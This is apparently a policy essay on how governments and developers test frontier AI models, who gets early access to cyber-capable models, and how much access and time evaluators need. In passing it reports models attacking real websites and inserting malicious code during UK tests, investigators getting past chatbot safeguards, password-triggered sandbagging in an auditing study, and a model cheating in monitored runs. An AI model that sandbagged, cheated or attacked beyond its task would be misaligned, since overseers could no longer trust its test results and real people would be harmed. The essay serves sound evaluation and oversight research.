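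The institute's own tests have also gone wrong. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's evaluations. The unapproved actions included attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code, according to *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, a Greek news report from Reporter.gr. To its credit, the institute disclosed the incidents itself. But governments ask for models with reduced safeguards, and a public mandate does nothing to contain such a model if the test environment has a security flaw.

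### Which country tests first

Britain's access depended on Washington as well as on the developers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026 and did not give it to UK AISI, although American testers had access. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. De Zoete told the committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. Some British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

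Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The companies had launched several models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

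Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted a senior US official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". UK AISI's early access to Astra seems to conflict with that policy, unless American agencies saw Astra first. The official also said the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

If a model can find unknown flaws in American government software, the US government has good reason to want time to repair them before more people use the model. That is a weaker reason to make Britain wait when the developer is about to sell the model anyway. UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, so even a short American review could use up all of the British institute's time unless the developer postponed the launch. Both countries would then lose a second opinion from an institute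 with a good record of finding problems.

Britain regained access in October. On the 12th, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described this as reversing a rule that required White House approval first. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, and the announcement did not list all the models being tested. It is therefore unclear whether the tests include Mythos 5.1, or whether US agencies still get access first when both countries want a model.

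Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping bring ministers and technology executives together. He said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but when reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he warned against assuming it would "when you're reliant on someone else's technology". The institute's scientific reputation had not protected its access in September, and the October agreement appears to depend on political goodwill, which could change again.

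### What a government can add

The best argument for state testers is that they know things about threats that private evaluators don't. An intelligence agency may know which systems a hostile country is trying to enter, which tools its hackers already have and which flaws in government networks remain unfixed. With that knowledge, it can judge whether a model would give an attacker something new. CAISI's classified testing and its taskforce of experts from several agencies are designed to use this knowledge.

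There is little public evidence that classified information gives governments an advantage in testing models, since they usually don't publish results that depend on it. UK AISI's published work on Mythos Preview used simulated networks that a well-funded private evaluator could presumably also build. It shows that a government can assemble a capable technical team, but not how much classified information improves a test.

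Governments can also create tests that developers have not seen. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale had run about 30 frontier models on it. They generally scored about 50%, and the best scored roughly 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question could have harmful uses, it usually answered. Max Fenkell, who manages Scale's government relations, argued that governments need their own tests because models learn the answers to widely distributed ones, which makes their scores less trustworthy. Scale's business gives him an interest in saying this, but OpenAI had the same concern about a cyber test it ran on Astra.

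Another advantage of a state institute is its public budget. It doesn't need fees from the companies it evaluates, and it can spend months on a test that no client would pay for. It can also run the same test on competing companies' models, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. But it still depends on developers for access. If it publishes harsh findings, a company can legally refuse to give it the next model, at least where access is voluntary.

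Government testers also answer to the public, in principle. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety, where the US government's road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Of these tasks, CAISI does a version of the testing for AI models, and the public sees little of what it learns.

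The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has shown that more openness is possible. In spring 2026 it covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare the four.

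GAO tested the models without asking the companies for special access. It published its conclusions and the companies' replies but withheld its prompts and methods. The models were already on sale, so the tests could not protect anyone before release. But GAO's approach shows that a government can inform the public about a dangerous capability without explaining how to exploit it.

### Secrecy, politics and money

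Critics sometimes underrate the case for keeping the American framework secret. Semafor's Reed argues that its main purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could be useful for both attack and defence and which a government would want to keep private anyway. Foreign governments could also learn from a published benchmark what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on it. Reed doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, so he thinks there may be less to hide than people fear.

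These arguments justify keeping the tests secret, but they don't explain why the government can't publish the time limits, the fact that a review has happened or a general description of the threshold. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability.

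Without such a screen, outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies its rules consistently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warns that classification may let officials widen or narrow the scope of review without public notice or consultation. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in September and criticism of the framework from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, also asked the White House to release the framework. Suspicions that officials might favour some companies may be wrong, but the government has no good way to disprove them while the process is secret.

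The risk of political pressure is easier to document. The administration hired a new CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. The administration has renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

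If that report is right, Cairncross would have a role in several parts of the system. The NSA's director must consult him before designating a model, and his office reportedly requested that new models be kept from Britain. He would also supervise some of the scientists who test the models. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to decisions on AI. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence of this, but a scientist who reports to a political appointee has less freedom to publish an inconvenient result.

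CAISI was already publishing less. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But on 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft document from the centre. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do.) Guidance on how to run a test is useful, but it doesn't give the public the results for a particular model.

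CAISI is also short of money and has lost staff. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget of about £66 million, even though most of the leading developers are based in the United States and none are in Britain. The NSA can presumably draw on its own experts for the cyber benchmark, but CAISI has fewer people to rely on for biology, chemistry and loss of control. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so industry opposition alone can't explain the shortage.

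Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI capabilities are increasing much faster than anyone's capacity to check them. He calls for standardised testing tools that are public and that people can interpret. Complete openness would be unwise for the most dangerous cyber tests, for the reasons Reed gives, but the case for secrecy is much weaker for tests of ordinary agent behaviour. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, so checking the booking isn't enough.

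Collecting models in one place also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems would be an attractive target because they would hold sensitive details about the models alongside data on cyber threats. The order requires protections against theft and misuse by insiders, but it relies on existing funds for its new tasks.

### A proposal for outside assessors

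Under the executive order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy proposal by Mingyan Liu that the Federation of American Scientists published in October 2026, argued that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. A benchmark that is too easy to trigger could delay harmless models, and one that misses an important skill could let a dangerous model reach customers without review.

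Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint Federally Funded Research and Development Centers as third-party assessors. These research organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

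The proposal is practical because it uses organisations that can already handle classified material. It would add time and cost to a review that lasts at most 30 days, but Liu considers this manageable. A more serious difficulty is that these centres depend for their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but less independent of the NSA, whose judgment they would be checking. Assessors chosen by Congress or NIST would be more independent, though they might need new security clearances and facilities.

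Outside assessors would not by themselves make the process public, since they could find a flaw in the benchmark and report it only to cleared officials. When Trump signed the order, four months before Liu's proposal, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended it as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. That description does not address who should check the NSA's decisions.

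## Which companies should receive a model early to prepare defences?

Liu also criticised the executive order for setting no criteria for the trusted partners that developers and the government choose together. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing such partners for months when Trump signed the order, and their programmes provide most of the evidence on whether early access helps companies prepare defences.

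### Why a head start might help

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can strike as soon as they find one exploitable flaw, but defenders have to write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. Developers give defenders the model first to make up for this delay.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of what defenders can gain. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers patched both flaws before Anthropic described them publicly.

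For any one flaw, the head start works if:

*time to find + time to patch + time to install < time until attackers have an equally capable model*

Attackers could get such a model if a partner's access leaks or a rival developer releases one, so defenders have until the earlier of these events to prepare.

The left side can easily add up to months. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and by convention researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. Together these take about two months, not counting the time to find and confirm the flaw.

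### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving early access to a model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

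The launch announcement described the partners' work but gave no criteria that other applicants could use to judge whether they qualified. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, was more specific. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access.

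The project had no fixed end date. In October Anthropic moved the project's members into the highest tier of the Cyber Verification Program, a wider scheme with published entry requirements.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI began earlier and admitted more people. It started a pilot in February, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised objective criteria and identity checks because it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Two days later, it named 17 early members in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Eight were large banks or investment firms, and most of the others were technology and security companies.

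In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that block cybersecurity requests, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity work. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the usual filters and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had joined Daybreak, but that total doesn't show how many had the specialised models.

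OpenAI declined to name the alpha testers who first received GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. A spokesperson told Fortune only that they included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme.

The table compares the current tiers, using OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
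| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, multi-factor login |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, building exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of competent testers, background checks, controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same security controls, managed devices, review with the US government |
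| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, monitoring, legal attestations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced flaw research, checking exploits | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, monitoring, legal attestations |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has delayed the Red Team reviews. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

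### Has the head start been long enough?

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) has the best evidence so far. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, though Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

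Anthropic published fuller figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 6,202 suspected serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

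The patching rate is low partly because many maintainers had only recently received the reports. Anthropic may also have missed patches released without public notice. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A better model would not have helped them much unless it also reduced the work of checking and repairing.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* project, run with the security company Trail of Bits, tries to do that work before contacting maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects and 661 tested patches. Maintainers accepted 458 patches, equal to 69% of those tested and 24% of the findings. The findings include unconfirmed problems, so these results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 14%, but they suggest that maintainers will accept most fixes if someone else has prepared them carefully.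 Neither company's count shows how many users have installed the patches.

Meanwhile, rivals were catching up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI was much faster. It released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Glasswing began, and the model matched Mythos Preview's first checkpoint on UK AISI's simulated corporate network. By 7 May OpenAI was also previewing a specialised cyber version, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

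Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing and one week after announcing the 150 new members. If Fable 5 had come without restrictions, the new members would have had almost no time to prepare. Their head start therefore depends more on whether the safeguards in public models work than on the number of weeks before release.

### Trusted partners in the executive order

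Executive Order 14409 says that early access for trusted partners should "promote secure innovation" and strengthen critical infrastructure. A separate section directs CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order doesn't require developers to choose any of these operators as trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service interprets "trusted partners" to include critical infrastructure companies.

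Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that nobody can properly assess an organisation's eligibility without criteria. A rejected hospital would not know what to improve, and an outsider could not tell whether officials had favoured a well-connected bank. Liu wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. An applicant could qualify by maintaining widely used code or running a power grid, whatever its size or relationship with the developer.

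An organisation can do essential work and still have poor security, so besides function, the criteria would need to include minimum controls on who can use the model and some evidence that the applicant can act on what it finds. Publishing the criteria need not help attackers much. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts for each tier but warns that meeting a description does not guarantee approval, so it can still reject a suspicious applicant.

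The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. If it works, it could reduce duplicate reports and direct help to overloaded maintainers. That may matter more than giving another large company early access.

### Four applicants

Suppose four applicants ask for early access to a model like Mythos Preview:

- A large American bank has 60 million customers, writes much of its own software and employs hundreds of security staff.
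- A small American hospital network treats 200,000 people a year and buys nearly all its software.
- A volunteer maintains a code library that a billion devices use, working on it in the evenings.
- A foreign utility supplies electricity to five million people and has ten security staff.

These details are invented, and the rankings below are rough judgments based on them. Rank 1 gets access first.

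| Criterion | Bank | Hospital network | Maintainer | Foreign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People an attack could harm | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ability to repair flaws quickly | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Security of its access | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Lack of money and staff | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Function | 2= | 2= | 1 | 2= |

The maintainer ranks first in the function row because one patch to the library can protect everyone who uses it, perhaps including the other three applicants. The others tie because they all run essential services. A rule that put American organisations first would move the utility to last, even though it serves the same function as an American utility.

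Anthropic estimates how many people an attack could affect, which would favour the maintainer, but a developer worried about leaks might choose the bank. OpenAI gives priority for its subsidies to American defenders with limited resources, which would favour the hospital and the maintainer. All four look like plausible candidates for Defense Access under the Cyber Verification Program. The maintainer could not get Red Team Access as an individual, and the hospital would probably struggle to show that it had a qualified attack team. The utility might apply for Specialized Access to test its grid, but running critical infrastructure does not automatically qualify it.

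A sensible allocation would separate access to the model from access to repairs. The bank should get direct access to the model because it can use it immediately. The maintainer should be the first to receive confirmed reports and tested patches, along with funding for the time needed to review them. It should also get the model if that would help. The hospital's software suppliers should get the model early because the hospital can't rewrite their code. The hospital itself needs help installing patches without interrupting care. The utility should get the same terms as an American utility with equivalent controls, unless there is a specific security reason to refuse.

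Giving one applicant access to a model doesn't stop another from having it. The scarcer resources are staff to vet applicants, computing power and experts who can repair flaws. A developer could therefore admit all four at once and use its ranking only to decide who gets the most help.

### Commercial advantage and exclusion

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous capabilities away from the public while making money from them. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. According to Fortune, OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI also invites security companies to use its models to "build differentiated security offerings". A security company without access could lose customers to a competitor that has it, even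 if the competitor's engineers are less skilled.

The developers can reply that they have to choose somebody, and that repairs to shared software protect people who never receive the model. This is a good argument for giving access to Mozilla or the Linux Foundation. It is a weaker argument for giving access to a security company that sells a product built on the model, because much of the benefit goes to that company and its customers. Offering the same published terms to every qualified vendor would reduce the problem. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run projects like Glasswing, which would take some of these choices away from the company that profits from them.

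Small organisations complain instead about limited access to advanced cyber tools. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need these tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members in June. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from frontier models.

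Anthropic's main approach is to give people the model's results without access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return a suggested patch or a security alert. The user can't ask the model for an exploit. This is probably the safest way to help a small hospital, although someone there still has to act on the alert. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

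OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this is credit for OpenAI's own products, so it may cost the company much less than $1 billion in cash. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying does not guarantee funding or access. A hospital could also build its defences around the credits and then be unable to afford the service when they run out.

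Foreign organisations have even less certainty. OpenAI's subsidies started in the United States, with partner countries to follow, and it promised Daybreak Blue access at half price to every verified government entity under its US government programme. The US government helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier, and its export control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that it can cut off a model altogether. It has a legitimate interest in keeping attack tools from hostile states, but that doesn't justify making a trustworthy foreign utility wait behind an American one. Both may run the same software, and an attacker who learns of a flaw in one can try to exploit it in the other.

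### Leaks

Each new partner gives attackers another way to reach the model. Suppose each partner has an independent 0.5% chance of letting an attacker use its account during the head start. The chance that this happens with at least one of *n* partners is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 22% for 50 partners, 63% for 200 and almost 100% for 2,000. The real probabilities are unknown and differ between partners, but vetting that is good enough for 50 partners may be inadequate for 2,000.

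A stolen account is less serious than a stolen model because partners use these models through servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the developer can close an account when it notices misuse. To help detect misuse, Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data, with some exemptions, and OpenAI may restrict access for customers who want no data kept. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks will not prevent all misuse. The safest compromise is to give many organisations access to defensive tools and few access to exploit development, which is roughly what both companies now do.

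Attackers could also steal the findings. A list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be valuable even to attackers without access to the model, and Glasswing found flaws faster than maintainers could deal with them. For many early findings, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing the flaw, but every partner and maintainer still has to protect its own reports.

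### Partners are not independent testers

OpenAI calls the organisations with early access to Astra "alpha testers", a phrase that could mislead readers. Fortune reports that OpenAI watches how the model performs for these organisations and decides when to expand access. They are helping to test a product, and the arrangement does not require them to publish what they find.

Partners can still supply useful evidence. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious, and judged its false alarm rate to be better than human testers'. This is some evidence of the model's ability to find flaws in real software, which a simulated network can't fully show. But a developer usually chooses which partners' comments to publish, and a partner that depends on continued access has a reason to avoid criticising the model.

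OpenAI treated evaluators separately from defenders in April, when it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and UK AISI specifically to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic likewise listed "safety testers" separately from infrastructure providers and software maintainers when it described who it wanted to add to Glasswing. Developers could state in every launch announcement which organisations received the model to defend their own systems, which received it for evaluation, and which of them were free to publish their findings.

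## How much access and time does a sound test need?

An organisation that receives a model to evaluate may still have too little access or time to do so properly. Developers and evaluators have also lacked shared terms for how much access a test needs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. To make access agreements clearer, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three Access Levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level specifies what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluation lasts.

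### The three Access Levels

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | AL2 plus activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom objective, full access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, how the filters work, brief statements about internal tests | AL1 plus deployment settings and detailed internal test methods | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules for staff access |
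| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Token probabilities are the odds a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Activations are the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Gradients show how a small change to each weight would change the output.

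With AL1, an evaluator can find out whether the model gives dangerous help once its refusals and filters are off, and whether its written reasoning contains obvious signs of deception. The evaluator can't find out how much more dangerous further training would make the model. They also can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, because no one can try every possible input.

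AL2 lets the evaluator do that further training and measure the result, which gives a more reliable upper limit on a dangerous capability. Token probabilities also make scores more precise for the same number of runs. But the evaluator still can't examine the model's internal computations, so a model that left something important out of its written reasoning could mislead them.

With AL3 access, an evaluator can look inside the model for signs that it is withholding an answer or has recognised a test. The evaluator can also compare the developer's claims about its own tests with the full transcripts. Even this access can't prove that a behaviour never occurs, and the methods for interpreting a model's internals are still error-prone. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

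They considered AL2 "clearly within reach", and developers already provide parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI details of their filters, including known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign to requests. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) supplied internal models with raw chains of thought. Developers are further behind on time, since most of the access periods they have disclosed are shorter than the 20 business days in AL1, a figure that comes from the EU code.

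The labels are not yet consistent enough to use in a contract on their own. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three names but moves the raw chain of thought and the system prompt to AL2. A developer could therefore promise "AL1 access" and withhold the model's reasoning from an evaluator who expected to receive it.

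### How limited access produces false negatives

A false negative is a test that misses a dangerous capability the model has. The simplest cause is that the model refuses the task, as happened in SecureBio's longer biology tasks for GPT-5. Safety training can hide knowledge without removing it. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues efficiently undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat by fine-tuning it. An evaluator without a helpful-only version or fine-tuning access may therefore report a low score for a model that an attacker could easily make more helpful.

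Weak tools also lower scores. An agent's performance depends on the program that connects the model to its tools and on how long it is allowed to work, so UK AISI's token limit may have caused its tests to understate Mythos Preview's ability. If a developer has a better agent program than its evaluator, the evaluator could underestimate the model even with unlimited queries. AL3 would include details of how that program works, but AL1 and AL2 would not.

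Sandbagging is harder to deal with because the model itself produces the misleading result. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. UK AISI ran the study with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI as a game between a red team and a team of investigators. The red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. With the password, each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, to show that it still had the ability. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

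A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours, about a working week for a team of four, to identify the sandbagging models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models, and they classified two correctly.

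That score understates how useful fine-tuning was. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. This is enough for an evaluator who only needs to know how capable a model is, but it is less helpful for determining whether the model was sandbagging, because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too.

The game also complicates the argument for white-box access, because the blue team could already read activations in the first phase and still did badly. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also flagged the red team's decoy habits, and the blue team struggled to decide which warnings to trust. This suggests that developers should offer fine-tuning before activations when the goal is to measure a concealed capability.

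The result warrants caution. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team, and models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to. The demonstration also had to come from the kind of test on which the model was sandbagging, because training on other tests didn't work. An evaluator therefore needs at least one correct solution, which may be hard to get for a long, open-ended task that no person has completed.

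### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

Even a model that hides nothing can pass a test by luck. Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each independent run. The chance that it never occurs in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that number has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs (ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001)) to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With only 300 runs, the chance is about 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

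| True rate of the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3% |

If a model causes an incident in 1 of every 1,000 runs, an evaluator with 300 runs will probably see none. But 300 runs without an incident only support the claim that the rate is probably below about 1%. If customers used the model a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 incidents daily.

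METR's 385 monitored runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were enough to catch its cheating, but a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have had only a 32% chance of appearing in them.

Query limits can make 3,000 runs impossible. Suppose each run of an agent takes 200 requests to the model and the developer allows 60 requests a minute. The 3,000 runs would need 600,000 requests, which would take almost seven days of continuous use. With three days of access, one of them spent on setup, the evaluator could complete 864 runs and would have a 58% chance of seeing the behaviour. A bug that forced the evaluator to start again could use up the rest of the window. Raising the limit to 600 requests a minute would cut the time for 3,000 runs to about 17 hours, so a developer in a hurry can help a lot by providing more capacity.

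The formula also assumes that the evaluator recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If an automated monitor catches only half the cases, the evaluator needs about 6,000 runs. Running one prompt 3,000 times also gives little evidence about how the model will respond to a different prompt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single attempt can miss. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safeguards. They first took one answer to each request, using the most likely word at every step. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

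| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who sent each request once would have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B was almost perfectly safe. The larger numbers may be somewhat too high, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a judge that rarely errs is likely to make a mistake somewhere in 10,000 answers. The models are also much smaller than frontier models and have weaker safeguards. Still, the gap is large enough that one refusal is only weak evidence of safety.

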